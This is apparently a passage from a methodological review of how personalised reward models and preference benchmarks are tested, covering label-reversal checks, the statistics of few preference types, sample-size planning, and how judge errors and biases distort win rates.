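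Clarity was a reason for 48% of the choices, thoroughness for 39%, accuracy for 29%, conciseness for 15% and humour for 1.4%. Reasons varied by subject. Humour and originality were more common in questions about the arts, and humour was almost absent from those about computing.

Vodrahalli and colleagues report that the 21 categories cover more than 89% of the preferences. They seem to have counted how often each reason occurred, because the categories contain only 2,752 of the 4,469 descriptions, or 62%. The cut-off also removed 209 categories for being rare. A religious visitor's wish for an answer that affirms their faith could easily be among them, especially since GPT-4o was asked for "stylistic" reasons.

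To check the reasons, the researchers recruited 50 people, gave each 20 questions, and told them which answer had been preferred. The participants ticked GPT-4o's reason more than 70% of the time and "other reason(s)" about 8% of the time. This shows that the reasons are plausible, but the participants were guessing why the visitors had made their choices, and nobody asked the visitors themselves.

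A further experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues gives better evidence that some of the categories matter. They trained language models on the choices in one category at a time, and for nearly 40% of the categories, scores on the relevant quality rose significantly. Training on the "concise" choices made answers about 60% shorter.

These categories are reasons for individual choices, not types of people. But if each person either had or lacked each of the 21 preferences, there would be 2²¹ possible profiles, or about two million. Real people surely fit only a small fraction of these, since hardly anyone wants inaccurate or unclear answers. Even so, the two types in UF-P-2 and the eight profiles in P-SOUPS cover very few of the ways people could differ.

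### Reversing a user's past choices

One common way to personalise a reward model is to put a few of the user's past comparisons in its prompt. If the model has learned to use them, its predictions should change when the choices are reversed, for example so that a user who preferred the more helpful answers now appears to prefer the less helpful ones.

*Using Context Is Not Enough*, published in September 2026, reports this test on UF-P-2, UF-P-4 and PersonalLLM. The researchers trained two small language models, with 0.5 billion and 1 billion parameters, to predict a choice from four past comparisons. They swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels on some of the past comparisons without changing the text of the questions or answers. They kept only the cases where every simulated user consistent with the new labels would make the opposite choice on the test question.

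About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same after the labels changed. A model that interpreted the labels correctly would have changed all of them. Because the rest of the prompt stayed the same, this result isolates the labels' effect.

The past comparisons did affect the models. On UF-P-2, including them raised the smaller model's accuracy on its training data from 48% to 97%, and the larger one's from 50% to almost 100%. But on new questions the two models scored only 53% and 52%.

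Memorisation would explain this pattern. The two types in UF-P-2 always disagree, so the model cannot determine which choice is correct without the past comparisons. The researchers drew each set of four past comparisons at random from a pool of 100, which allows 3.9 million sets for about 7,500 training examples. Nearly every example therefore came with its own set, and the model could memorise which answer went with each set of old questions. That would work perfectly in training but would not help afterwards. The researchers likewise suspect that the models relied on cues such as which questions the user had asked before.

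Telling the models to pay attention to the labels did not solve the problem. The share of changed predictions rose from 7% to 9% on UF-P-2 and fell from 21% to 8% on UF-P-4.

The researchers' own method, P-TTT, builds the direction of each choice into the model. For every past comparison, it adjusts some of the model's weights by

η × v × (k₊ − k₋)ᵀ

where k₊ and k₋ are lists of numbers that represent the chosen and rejected answers, v is a direction linked to higher reward, and η sets the size of the step. Reversing the labels swaps k₊ and k₋, so the adjustment has the same size but the opposite sign.

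With P-TTT, about 78% of the correct predictions changed when the labels did. The rest can stay the same because P-TTT adds its adjustment for each user to a reward gap shared by all users. Suppose the shared model puts answer A ahead by 0.5 points. If the user's past choices add 1 point to A's lead, reversing them puts A behind by 0.5, and the prediction changes. If they add only 0.3, reversing them leaves A ahead by 0.2, and the prediction stays the same.

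The next table gives the smaller model's accuracy on the test data.

| | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 49.9% | 58.4% | 48.8% |
| Past comparisons in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% | 51.1% |
| P-TTT | 75.4% | 64.0% | 61.3% |

A poor system is hardest to spot on UF-P-4, where a model that largely ignored the labels came within 4 points of the best method, compared with 22 points on UF-P-2. Larger language models may read the labels better than these small ones did. Past comparisons did help the 70-billion-parameter model in the SynthesizeMe tests, but the researchers did not reverse the labels, so they could not tell whether the model had used the choices or just the questions.

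### Giving users one another's parameters

Another check is to leave the system unchanged and give it information about the wrong person. If it has learned anything specific to individuals, its results should get worse.

Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, did this with XRec, a dataset in which a system explains why a product or place would suit a particular user. A language model wrote 64 explanations for each case, with a summary of the user in its prompt, and a second model picked one. The researchers used ROUGE-L to measure how closely the chosen text matched what the user had written. ROUGE-L is a score from 0 to 1 based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order.

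The researchers compared several personalised methods, including VPL, PAL and GPO, each of which learned about a user from up to eight past interactions. They then replaced each user's fitted parameters or past examples with another user's. The average ROUGE-L score of the selected texts changed by at most 0.0008. On the Amazon part of the data, VPL scored 0.263 and GPO 0.269, so a change of 0.0008 is about 0.3% of either score. Their own selection model, which used the summary of the user but no labelled choices, scored 0.264.

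This test isolates what the fitted parameters add to the rest of the system, which was almost nothing. The system could still have picked different texts with the fitted parameters than without them, if those texts matched equally well. The test covered only XRec, because the other datasets in the study had no labelled choices for fitting the parameters.

The researchers suggest that the summary in the prompt had already personalised all 64 texts, leaving little for the selection step to do. This is plausible, but they did not repeat the test on texts written without the summary. Eight interactions may also have been too few to learn a user's individual preferences, or the users' preferences may have been similar. Whatever the reason, a good score on this benchmark is not evidence that a method has fitted its parameters to the right person.

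### Holding general quality equal

A system can also pass a personalisation test if the answer the user prefers is better overall. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried to rule this out by making both answers good. They took 2,830 questions from LaMP-QA, each from a different user. For each question, the dataset includes the user's earlier questions and a list of points that a good answer for that person should cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that covered these points and another that avoided them.

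Five people divided the answers among themselves and rated them from 1 to 5, and Gemini rewrote those that fell short. The table gives the range of average ratings across the three subject areas (the arts, lifestyle and society).

| Quality | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.94–4.99 | 4.55–4.72 |
| Relevance | 4.97–4.99 | 4.50–4.63 |
| Helpfulness | 4.89–4.97 | 4.30–4.55 |
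| Coverage of the user's points | 4.84–4.93 | 1.44–1.49 |

The chosen and rejected answers differ mainly in the intended way, but they are only roughly equal in general quality. The rejected answers were rated about 0.3 to 0.7 points lower on every measure of general quality in every subject area.

A reward model with no information about the user would score 50% if general quality were truly equal and the user's points were unrelated to it. Ma and colleagues gave the models only the question and the answers, and the best of them, Gemini 3 Flash, scored between 72% and 76%. These scores don't show a struggle with personalisation, as they describe it, because the models had no information about the user. Gemini scored 98–99% when given the user's list of points, so only the top quarter of the scale measures personalisation.

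Ma and colleagues attribute the high scores to an overlap between what individuals want and what is generally sensible. One user's list, for instance, included communicating with a supervisor, which is good advice for almost anyone with a problem at work. Writing style may also have helped. A simple program given only how often an answer used common words such as "the" and "of" picked the preferred answer 61–65% of the time, and another that used features such as length and punctuation scored 62–65%. Several of the reward models did no better than that on the arts questions. But paraphrasing all the answers changed the accuracy of six reward models by at most 2.1 points, so those models did not rely on exact wording.

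Giving the models real information about the user did not always make them more accurate. Adding a user's earlier questions to the prompt generally made existing reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the original level, when a separate model first turned those questions into a list of likely points. Among reward models trained for the purpose, including a user profile helped in 12 of 15 comparisons with an 8-billion-parameter model but in only 5 of 15 with a 3-billion-parameter one. In each subject area, the most accurate of these trained models was an ordinary Bradley–Terry model without the profile, at 69–71%, although one appendix suggests that it still received some information about the user.

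Ma and colleagues also tested whether the benchmark predicts how useful a reward model is in practice. They used six reward models to train a small language model, then had a larger one check the answers against each user's points. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the quality of the trained models was 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. When the reward models only picked the best of 16 answers, the correlation was 0.26. Two older personalised benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. Six models are too few to establish correlations of this size. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy ranked second in both practical tests.

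## What can a test with only a few preference types prove?

Several benchmarks for personalised reward models have between two and eight types of user. Suppose a new method predicts preferences 4 percentage points more accurately than a pooled model, on average over three types. Its developers might want to make any of three claims:

- The method works on the three types they tested.
- It works on other types.
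- It keeps working as one system has to serve more and more types.

A test with only a few preference types can show that a method works for those types, but it provides little evidence that the method works for others. Even the first claim requires enough people of each type, enough comparisons from them, and separate results for each type. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (2026) comes close to meeting these requirements. Its method, P-GRPO, adapts a common reinforcement learning algorithm, GRPO, by keeping separate reward statistics for each group of users. A language model judged P-GRPO's answers better than ordinary GRPO's in every group on both datasets. But these groups were also used in training, so the result isn't evidence that the method works for anyone outside them.

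A claim about other preference types needs a test on many types, or on types that the developers kept out of training. Barreto and colleagues similarly distinguish *intra-user* generalisation, which is predicting new choices by the raters in the training data, from *inter-user* generalisation, which is predicting anyone's choices. A new person can still belong to a familiar type, so success with new people doesn't guarantee success with new types.

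The claim about growing numbers needs a series of tests in which the number of types rises and everything else stays the same.

### Why more comparisons don't help for long

Suppose a test covers K types, with m people of each type and n comparisons from each person. The measured average gain can differ from the true average over all types for three reasons: the method helps some types more than others, it helps some people within a type more than others, and each comparison involves luck. If the types, people and comparisons are independent random samples, the variance of the average gain is

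T/K + P/(K × m) + C/(K × m × n)

where T is the variance of the true gain between types, P is its variance between people of the same type, and C is the variance between one person's comparisons. The square root of the total is the standard error.

Suppose the gain typically varies by 3 points between types and by 6 points between people of the same type, so T is 9 and P is 36. C comes from scoring each comparison +100 if only the new method predicts it correctly, −100 if only the pooled model does, and 0 otherwise. If exactly one of them is right on 20% of comparisons, C is about 0.2 × 100², or 2,000.

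| Types | People per type | Comparisons each | Type term | Person term | Comparison term | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 10 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 1.33 | 2.14 |
| 3 | 50 | 100 | 3.00 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 1.84 |
| 6 | 25 | 10 | 1.50 | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.75 |

Doubling the number of types reduces the error more than collecting ten times as many comparisons, and it requires no extra judgements. With three types, even unlimited people and comparisons would leave a standard error of 1.73, because the type term is divided only by K, the number of types.

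Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured a similar limit for language models that grade other systems. Some systems do better with one judge than with another, just as a method may suit one type better than another. On three of four sets of questions, two judges grading 30 answers from each system gave more reliable scores than a single judge could with any number of answers. On the fourth set, a single judge would have needed 153 answers from each system to match the two judges. But when the judges compared answers in pairs instead of grading them one at a time, this variation almost disappeared and one judge was enough. Similarly, a few types would be enough if the gain hardly varied between types, but a test with only a few types can't measure that variation well.

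### Gains of 4, 1 and 7 points

Suppose the gains on three types are 4, 1 and 7 points. The average is 4 and the standard deviation is 3, so the standard error is 3/√3, or 1.73. Researchers don't have to estimate T, P and C separately for this calculation, because all three contribute to the spread of the measured gains.

With a large sample, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors on each side of the average. Three gains give only a rough estimate of the spread, so Student's t distribution raises the multiplier to 4.30. The interval is therefore 4 ± 7.5, or about −3.5 to 11.5. The method's true average effect across types could be harmful, or more than twice the measured gain.

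If eight types had the same average and standard deviation, the standard error would be 1.06 and the multiplier 2.36, so the interval would run from about 1.5 to 6.5. Slightly more than half of the narrowing comes from the smaller multiplier. The three gains are compatible with a true standard deviation from 1.6 to 19 points, and eight gains would narrow this range to between 2 and 6.

These intervals also assume that gains follow a bell curve across types, and three numbers are too few to check this. If a method helps most types a little but fails badly on a few, a test with three types will probably miss the failures.

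### When every type improves

A *sign test* doesn't assume a bell curve, because it counts only how many types improved. If the method made no difference, each type would be equally likely to improve or get worse, so the chance of all K types moving in the same direction would be 2 × 0.5ᴷ. This is the two-sided p-value when every type improves.

| Types, all improved | p-value | Largest share of types the method could fail to help (95% confidence) |
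|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 78% |
| 3 | 0.25 | 63% |
| 4 | 0.125 | 53% |
| 5 | 0.063 | 45% |
| 6 | 0.031 | 39% |
| 10 | 0.002 | 26% |

Improvement on both of two preference types is no more surprising than two coin tosses landing the same way. To give a p-value below 0.05, the test needs at least six types if all of them improve, or at least nine if one gets worse and the rest improve.

A method that helped only 37% of all preference types would have a 5% chance of helping three out of three randomly chosen ones. To show with 95% confidence that a method fails on no more than a tenth of types, researchers would need to test it on 29 randomly chosen types without a failure.

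A test that requires a method to help all six types can also easily miss a good method, since one that helps 90% of types has only a 53% chance of helping all six. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, had the same problem when they planned a test of whether language models treat social groups in Iraq equally. Part of the test uses pairs of requests that differ only in the group they mention, and counts the pairs where the model refuses just one. With six such pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting unequal treatment only if about 96% of refusals fall on the same side. With 15 pairs, 84% is enough. Before running any models, they therefore enlarged this part of the test from 30 pairs to 50 and decided to report groups of fewer than 25 pairs as "insufficient sample".

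The sign test treats the types as independent, but many are not. If one type is a preference for concise answers and another is a preference for detailed ones, a method that learns to recognise preferences about length will probably help with both, so counting them as two independent successes overstates the evidence.

### When designers choose the types

Defenders of small tests can reply that the preference types aren't a random sample. Developers choose helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness because these objectives matter to them, so it makes little sense to ask what would have happened if they had drawn three others.

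This is a fair reply if the developers want to know only about those three types. Statisticians would then call the types *fixed*, and the type term would no longer count as error. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models to rate language learners' replies, explains the same choice for the rating models. Researchers can treat the models as fixed if they care about those particular ones, but should treat them as random if they want to draw conclusions about competent models in general.

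In the example with 50 people per type and ten comparisons each, dropping the type term reduces the standard error from 2.14 to 1.25, so an average gain of 4 points has an interval of about 2.5 points on either side. This is good evidence that the method would help other people of the same three types, but not that it handles "diverse preferences". *PaintBench* (2026), a test of image editing, is unusually clear about this kind of limit. It treats its list of tasks as fixed and explains that its intervals show how much an average might change with different examples of those tasks, not with different tasks.

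The reply also gives reason to doubt the wider interval of −3.5 to 11.5, which applies only to types chosen in the same way as the first three. Developers may have picked types that their method handles well, so the true uncertainty about other types could be greater.

Developers who choose the preference types themselves should pick ones that differ in as many relevant ways as possible. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) proves a version of this for training. The theorem assumes that people share the same features but weight them differently, as in the reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues. Under some technical conditions, a simple learning method eventually stops making mistakes that add to its total loss if users' weights vary in every direction that could change which answer is best. Otherwise, the total loss keeps growing with the logarithm of the number of interactions,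 even for the best method in a broad class.

Suppose the features are detail, warmth and caution, but none of the users in the training data cares about caution. The system can't learn from their choices what a cautious answer looks like, however many comparisons they make. Kang's theorem is about training, but tests have the same limit. A test with ten types that differ only in their preferences for length and tone can't show whether a method works for people who care about caution.

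### Keeping whole types out of training

To better test whether a method works on types it wasn't trained on, developers remove every comparison made by people of one type and train the system on the rest. They then give it a few comparisons from each person of the missing type and test it on those people's other comparisons. Repeating this for each type gives one result per type.

Keeping individual people out of training is easier than keeping out whole preference types, but it is a weaker test. *One Adapts to Any* used 40 annotators from Reddit TLDR, each of whom had judged thousands of pairs of summaries, with 20 for training and 20 for testing. If a fifth of all annotators belong to some type, the chance that none of the 20 people in training belongs to it is about 1%. So although the test used new people, most of their types had probably already appeared in training.

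The difficulty also depends on which types stay in training. In P-SOUPS, developers could leave out users who want brief answers and keep those who want detailed ones. Training would already have taught the system that length matters, so it would only have to reverse the preference. Leaving out both types would test whether it can learn about length from a few comparisons.

It helps to report gains on familiar and held-out types side by side. If a method gains 4 points on types in its training data and 1 point on the others, most of its advantage depends on having seen the type before. Reporting only the overall average would hide this.

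Developers who test on held-out preference types still need enough of them. Success on two out of two gives a p-value of 0.5 in a two-sided sign test. If developers leave out one type at a time, the training sets overlap heavily, so the results are not fully independent. Developers can also tune their method until it does well on the held-out types, which are then no longer held out. To prevent this, someone else should choose the types, or the developers should fix the list before they start.

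### From a few types to many

A method can work on each new type separately and still fail when one system has to serve all of them. Two types form one pair that might conflict, four form six pairs, and ten form 45. As types are added, the system also has to tell more of them apart using the same few comparisons from each person.

*Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) reports that its method keeps its advantage across "expanded preference dimensions". The researchers expanded from two objectives, safety and helpfulness, to three by adding truthfulness. The method improved the sum of the three scores by 16–32% over its rivals. This is a good result for those three objectives, but it is limited evidence about larger numbers of objectives because the researchers added only one.

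Results from only two numbers of preference types can't show the shape of a trend. Suppose a method gains 8 points with two types and 6 with four. If the gain falls by one point with each extra type, it reaches zero at ten types. If it falls by a quarter each time the number of types doubles, it is still about 4 points at ten. Tests with eight or ten types would distinguish between these two trends.

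*GraphAllocBench* (2026) has a wider range, though its task is allocating resources and involves no language model. Performance stayed fairly stable when the number of objectives quadrupled, provided the model was large enough and trained for long enough. But each objective was simple and depended on a different product. The researchers also measured success by the share of resources used, because calculating the true Pareto front would have taken too long. The results show that having more objectives isn't necessarily a problem, but they provide little evidence about objectives that conflict in complicated ways.

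The evidence from language models is less encouraging. VPL's lead over the pooled model was much smaller with four types than with two, but the four types also disagreed less, so the number of types wasn't the only thing that changed. A cleaner test would add types while keeping disagreement and the data per type constant. A second test could keep the total data constant, since developers with a limited budget will have less data for each type as the number of types grows.

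### More raters or more items?

Studies of human ratings have looked at a related question, whether to spend a fixed budget asking many people about a few items or a few people about many. They don't divide people into preference types, but they help researchers choose how many people and prompts to use.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated tests that compare an ideal model with a slightly worse one. The best design depended on what they measured. When they measured how far each model was from the average human rating, collecting up to 100 ratings per item could be worthwhile. When they counted the items on which each model came closer to the human average, using more items was better. Extra ratings might change two models' errors on an item from 0.10 and 0.12 to 0.11 and 0.12 without changing which model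 is closer.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the work to categorical ratings. For every dataset they tried, 1,000 ratings or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), in *Building better AI benchmarks*, recommend using more items to find out whether a model matches the majority, and more raters to find out whether it captures the range of opinion. They say the usual three to five raters are often too few. An older study, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), supports using more items to rank systems, because rating a set of documents once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many twice.

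The earlier simulations treated every rating as independent, although the same person usually rates many items. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tracked who gave each rating. One of their datasets, DICES, has 350 chatbot conversations that the same 123 people rated for safety. With 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy rose from 0.019 to 0.045 when the simulation accounted for who gave each rating. On a dataset of toxic comments, where the same people rated batches of 20, the number of ratings needed rose from 500 to 2,500.

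These results came from a fairly large difference between the models, with 30% of one model's responses altered at random. When the researchers altered 20% and tracked the raters, even 50,000 ratings weren't enough to detect the difference in accuracy on DICES. The person term in the variance formula presents the same problem, because more ratings from the same people can't reduce it.

A test of average gain is most similar to counting wins, so it should use many prompts. It should also use many people, because it measures their preferences. Asking 20 or more people about the same prompt is instead useful for finding out whether the prompt divides them.

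Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, studied how many annotators that takes. They measure polarisation by looking for a second peak in the ratings. They move outward from the most common rating, find the largest step up from one rating to the next, and divide it by the height of the main peak, so ratings with a single peak score zero. If 40% of people choose 1 on a five-point scale, 10% choose 2, nobody chooses 3, 10% choose 4 and 40% choose 5, the largest step up is from 10% to 40%, and polarisation is 0.3/0.4 = 0.75.

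Estimates became more reliable as the number of annotators per item rose to about 20, and improved little after that. Some uncertainty remained even with far more annotators. The evidence for 20 comes mainly from the DICES datasets, because the other two datasets in the study had only about five or six annotators per item. In those two, some disagreement didn't fit any possible grouping of the annotators present. Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos suspect that with so few annotators, the relevant groups had too few members. A list of types based on such data could easily be incomplete.

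### Dividing 3,000 judgements

Suppose developers already have training data and can collect 3,000 new judgements to compare a personalised reward model with a pooled one. Each person makes 20 comparisons, ten to adapt the system to that person and ten to test it. This allows for 150 people and 1,500 test comparisons. The developers must still choose how many preference types to divide the people among.

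The table uses the same variances as before and assumes the judgements are correct. The margin is the typical distance from the average gain to either end of its 95% interval, with preference types treated as a random sample.

| Types | People per type | Margin for the average over all types | Standard error for one type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | ±9.2 points | 2.2 points |
| 6 | 25 | ±4.5 | 3.1 |
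| 10 | 15 | ±3.6 | 4.0 |
| 15 | 10 | ±3.2 | 4.9 |
| 30 | 5 | ±2.8 | 6.9 |

If the developers care only about three particular types, they should use the first design, which gives the most accurate result for each one. If they want to make a claim about other types, testing ten is a reasonable choice. Ten is the smallest number in the table for which the margin of error around a measured gain of 4 points would typically exclude zero. Going from three types to ten cuts that margin by more than half, while going from ten to 30 cuts it by less than a quarter and leaves only five people to represent each type.

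Even with ten types, the true average gain would have to be about 5 points for the developers to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They should calculate this figure before collecting data, as Alseelawi and Aljumaily did, so that nobody mistakes a failure to find a gain for proof that there isn't one.

The best division depends on the variances, which the developers would have to estimate. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to estimate each source of variance from existing data and then calculate the error of a planned design. If the gain varied by 6 points between types instead of 3, the margin with ten types would be about 5 points, and a measured gain of 4 points would no longer be convincing.

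Recruitment may be the larger expense. If one type makes up 5% of the population, the developers would have to screen about 300 people to find 15. They should also give people different prompts as far as possible. If all 150 people judged the same ten test prompts, the result would depend heavily on those prompts, and the variance formula would need another term that adding people wouldn't reduce.

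The developers can use the same 1,500 test comparisons for all three claims. They first train the system on all ten types and report a result for each. They then train it five more times, leaving out a different pair of types each time, and test it on the missing pair. Finally, they train versions on two, four and eight types and test each version on the types it was trained on. Including the same two types in every version would show whether the system serves users with those preferences less well as it takes on more types.

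## How do wrong predictions of preference distort a comparison of systems?

A plan for 3,000 judgements by real people assumes that the judgements are right. Many tests instead use a *judge*, a reward model or language model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. A judge's mistakes can hide a real difference between two systems or make equally good systems look different.

### Accuracy on real people's choices

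*P-GenRM* compares judges on choices made by real Chatbot Arena users and PRISM participants. The table gives pairwise accuracy for judges built on the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1.

| Judge | Chatbot Arena, 8B / 70B | PRISM, 8B / 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model told nothing about the user | 56% / 57% | 52% / 54% |
| GPO, VPL and PAL | 57–58% / 58–59% | 57–58% / 58–60% |
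| Pooled reward model | 67% / 71% | 63% / 63% |
| Pooled reward model with SynthesizeMe persona | 70% / 72% | 63% / 64% |
| P-GenRM | 73% / 73% | 65% / 66% |
| P-GenRM, averaging 24 scores | 76% / – | 68% / – |

P-GenRM writes a description of the user and a weighted list of criteria for each question, then scores the answers against the list. The version in the last row averages 16 such scores with eight more based on the histories of similar users. Using only the eight scores from similar users lowered accuracy to 67% and 58%, so other people's histories were a poor substitute for the user's own. The standard errors are about 2 points on Chatbot Arena, so P-GenRM's 3-point lead over the persona method there could easily be due to chance. On PRISM, the standard errors are below 1 point for most methods.

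Other tests on real people give similar figures. Zhang and colleagues tested two leading reward models of 2024 against each MultiPref annotator's individual choices, and the models were right 64% and 65% of the time. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked 87 people to compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, since superseded, correctly predicted 58% of their strong preferences, even though it could read the relevant personal details. A small model trained on other participants' choices predicted 73%.

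### Why nobody can reach 100%

People do not always give the same preference twice. Ten participants in the ChatGPT study repeated 75 of their judgements three days later and favoured the same answer 68% of the time. They did so 74% of the time when they had first called an answer "much better" and 59% of the time when they had called it "slightly better".

The highest accuracy a judge could reach is probably above these figures, although the paper compares its model's 73% with the 74%. Suppose someone picks the same answer 80% of the time on every pair. They repeat their choice with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%, but a judge that always predicts their usual choice is right 80% of the time. If they are instead certain about 36% of pairs and choose at random on the rest, they also repeat themselves 68% of the time, but no judge can beat 68%. With consistency of 68%, the highest possible accuracy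 is therefore between 68% and 80%. For the strong preferences, the range is 74–85%.

Disagreement between people limits a pooled model in the same way. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the best single ranking could have matched between 73% and 84% of their choices. A personalised model can do better if the disagreement reflects lasting differences in taste. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) instead treats disagreement as unreliability, and estimates an average reliability of 0.65 for MultiPref's annotators. Calling them unreliable is unfair to many of them, since Zhang and colleagues traced most disagreements in the same data to matters such as length and format.

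Some pairs of answers are also close to ties. *PRISM-X* (2026) reports that participants in PRISM first rated answers from up to four models. At every later turn, they rated two answers from the same model, which differed only because of randomness in how the model generates text. Such answers are often similar, which may be one reason PRISM is harder to predict than Chatbot Arena.

How often people see a tie depends heavily on what they are asked to judge. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a test of judges in seven languages, annotators called 14% of English pairs a tie on overall quality, 52% on relevance and 96% on safety. In every language, at least 85% of pairs were ties on safety. A test of harmlessness on ordinary prompts may therefore contain very few pairs with a preference to predict.

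Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, worked out what happens when people must choose anyway. They use a version of the Bradley–Terry formula that allows ties:

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + θ × exp(r(B)))

Here θ is at least 1, and larger values make ties more common. If θ is 3 and A's reward is one point higher, people prefer A 47.5% of the time, prefer B 11% of the time, and call a tie 41.5% of the time. If they settle ties by tossing a coin, they choose A 68% of the time, so a judge that knew the true rewards would be right about only 68% of their choices. An ordinary reward model would also underestimate the gap in reward, at 0.77 points instead of 1. Liu and colleagues found that training with the formula that allows ties worked better than ordinary training, but they tested this only on ties labelled by language models, because few datasets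 contain ties marked by people.

Leaving out ties makes judges look much better. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), a judge and a native speaker picked the same winner 88–93% of the time when neither called a tie. The test used about 100 pairs in each of three languages, with one speaker per language. This suggests judges can recognise clear differences in helpfulness, but two good systems may rarely differ so clearly.

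### Random errors shrink a lead

A system's *win rate* is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer to a rival's. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives the formula for the win rate that a judge will measure for system A against system B:

measured = true × q₁ + (1 − true) × (1 − q₀)

The judge is right with probability q₁ when people prefer A and q₀ when they prefer B. Suppose people prefer A 60% of the time and the judge is right 65% of the time in both cases. The measured win rate is

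0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.53

A's lead over 50% has shrunk from 10 points to 3. In general, random errors multiply the lead by 2 × accuracy − 1, which is 0.3 here. The number of comparisons needed to detect a lead is roughly inversely proportional to the square of the lead, so detecting A's lead with this judge takes about 1/0.3² ≈ 11 times as many comparisons as it would with error-free judgements.

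The next table shows how many comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting A's lead in a two-sided test at the 5% level.

| Judge's accuracy | Measured win rate | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 60% | 194 |
| 85% | 57% | 398 |
| 75% | 55% | 783 |
| 65% | 53% | 2,178 |
| 55% | 51% | about 19,600 |

A language model can easily make 2,178 predictions, so developers can manage random errors if they know about them. These errors do more harm in a test with only a few hundred prompts, which would usually fail to detect A's lead if the judge were 65% accurate.

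The accuracy in the table is the judge's accuracy on answers from the two systems being compared. A published benchmark score may overstate it, because benchmarks often pair answers from very different models. Two versions of the same model tend to write similar answers, and a judge that is 70% accurate on a benchmark could be close to guessing on those pairs.

### Errors that favour one system

Suppose now that people like A and B equally, but A always writes longer answers and the judge has a bias towards length. It is right 75% of the time when a person prefers the longer answer and 55% when they prefer the shorter one. Its overall accuracy is still 65%, but the measured win rate is

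0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.60

A appears to win 60% of comparisons, 10 points above an even split. With 200 comparisons the 95% interval is about 53–67%, and with 20,000 it is 59.3–60.7%. Collecting more verdicts from this judge makes the false result look more certain. The bias can also hide a heavy defeat. If people preferred A only one time in six, A's measured win rate would still be exactly 50%.

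The ChatGPT study found a bias of this kind when it paired personalised answers, which drew on the participant's personal details, with ordinary answers, which did not. Among the strong preferences, people chose the personalised answer 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a reward model that also saw the personal details, chose it 81% of the time. Relying on either model would therefore give the wrong winner. The published figures imply that GPT-5.2 agreed with about 78% of people's choices for personalised answers but only about 42% of their choices against them. For Skywork, the figures were about 88% and 24%.

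This is a serious problem for research on personalisation, because a developer who used either judge would conclude that using personal details had helped. The participants preferred the personalised answer in 43% of comparisons when the system was instructed to use personal details sparingly, and in 35% when it was instructed to use them whenever possible. These pairs are not typical, since the researchers had picked those where personal details made the most difference, but a judge's verdict also matters most for such pairs.

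In the same study, people were more likely to approve of longer answers and answers with more headings, so a preference for long answers isn't always a mistake. The errors come from applying the average taste to everyone, including people who want short answers.

The same thing happens with user types. In Chakraborty and colleagues' experiment with groups of unequal size, a pooled reward model was 42% accurate for the smaller group. If 80% of that group preferred a new system to the old one, and the model's errors within the group were random, the model would give the new system a win rate of 0.8 × 0.42 + 0.2 × 0.58, or 45%, so a system built to help this group would appear to serve it worse than the old one.

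### Pairs on which people disagree

Zhang and colleagues tested whether a language model with a standard judging prompt would call a tie when people disagree about a pair, as one might hope. On MultiPref, it named a winner in 74% of the pairs that divided annotators and 73% of those on which they agreed. It named a winner less often, 43% of the time, only on pairs that most annotators had called a tie.

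It also favoured answers that complied with sensitive requests. On disputed pairs where one answer complied and the other refused, it picked the compliant answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. When both answers refused, it favoured those that suggested a solution or professional help over those that only stated an inability to comply. The researchers found the same preference for compliance in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests that uses a language model as its judge. Among the 50 prompts that looked most divisive, the judge preferred compliance in all 21 cases where some answers complied and others refused. A developer who had chosen to refuse such requests would lose points for a policy that many users support.

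Zhang and colleagues propose removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. To identify these prompts, they trained reward models to predict a spread of scores for each answer instead of a single number. Given one disputed and one undisputed pair of answers, the best of these models ranked the disputed pair as more divisive about 62% of the time on MultiPref and 65% on HelpSteer2, compared with 50% for guessing. Ordinary reward models did slightly worse than guessing. Removing disputed pairs makes sense for measuring general ability, but it would remove the evidence that matters from a test of whether a system serves different kinds of people. Scoring each person's choices separately is a better remedy for that kind of test.

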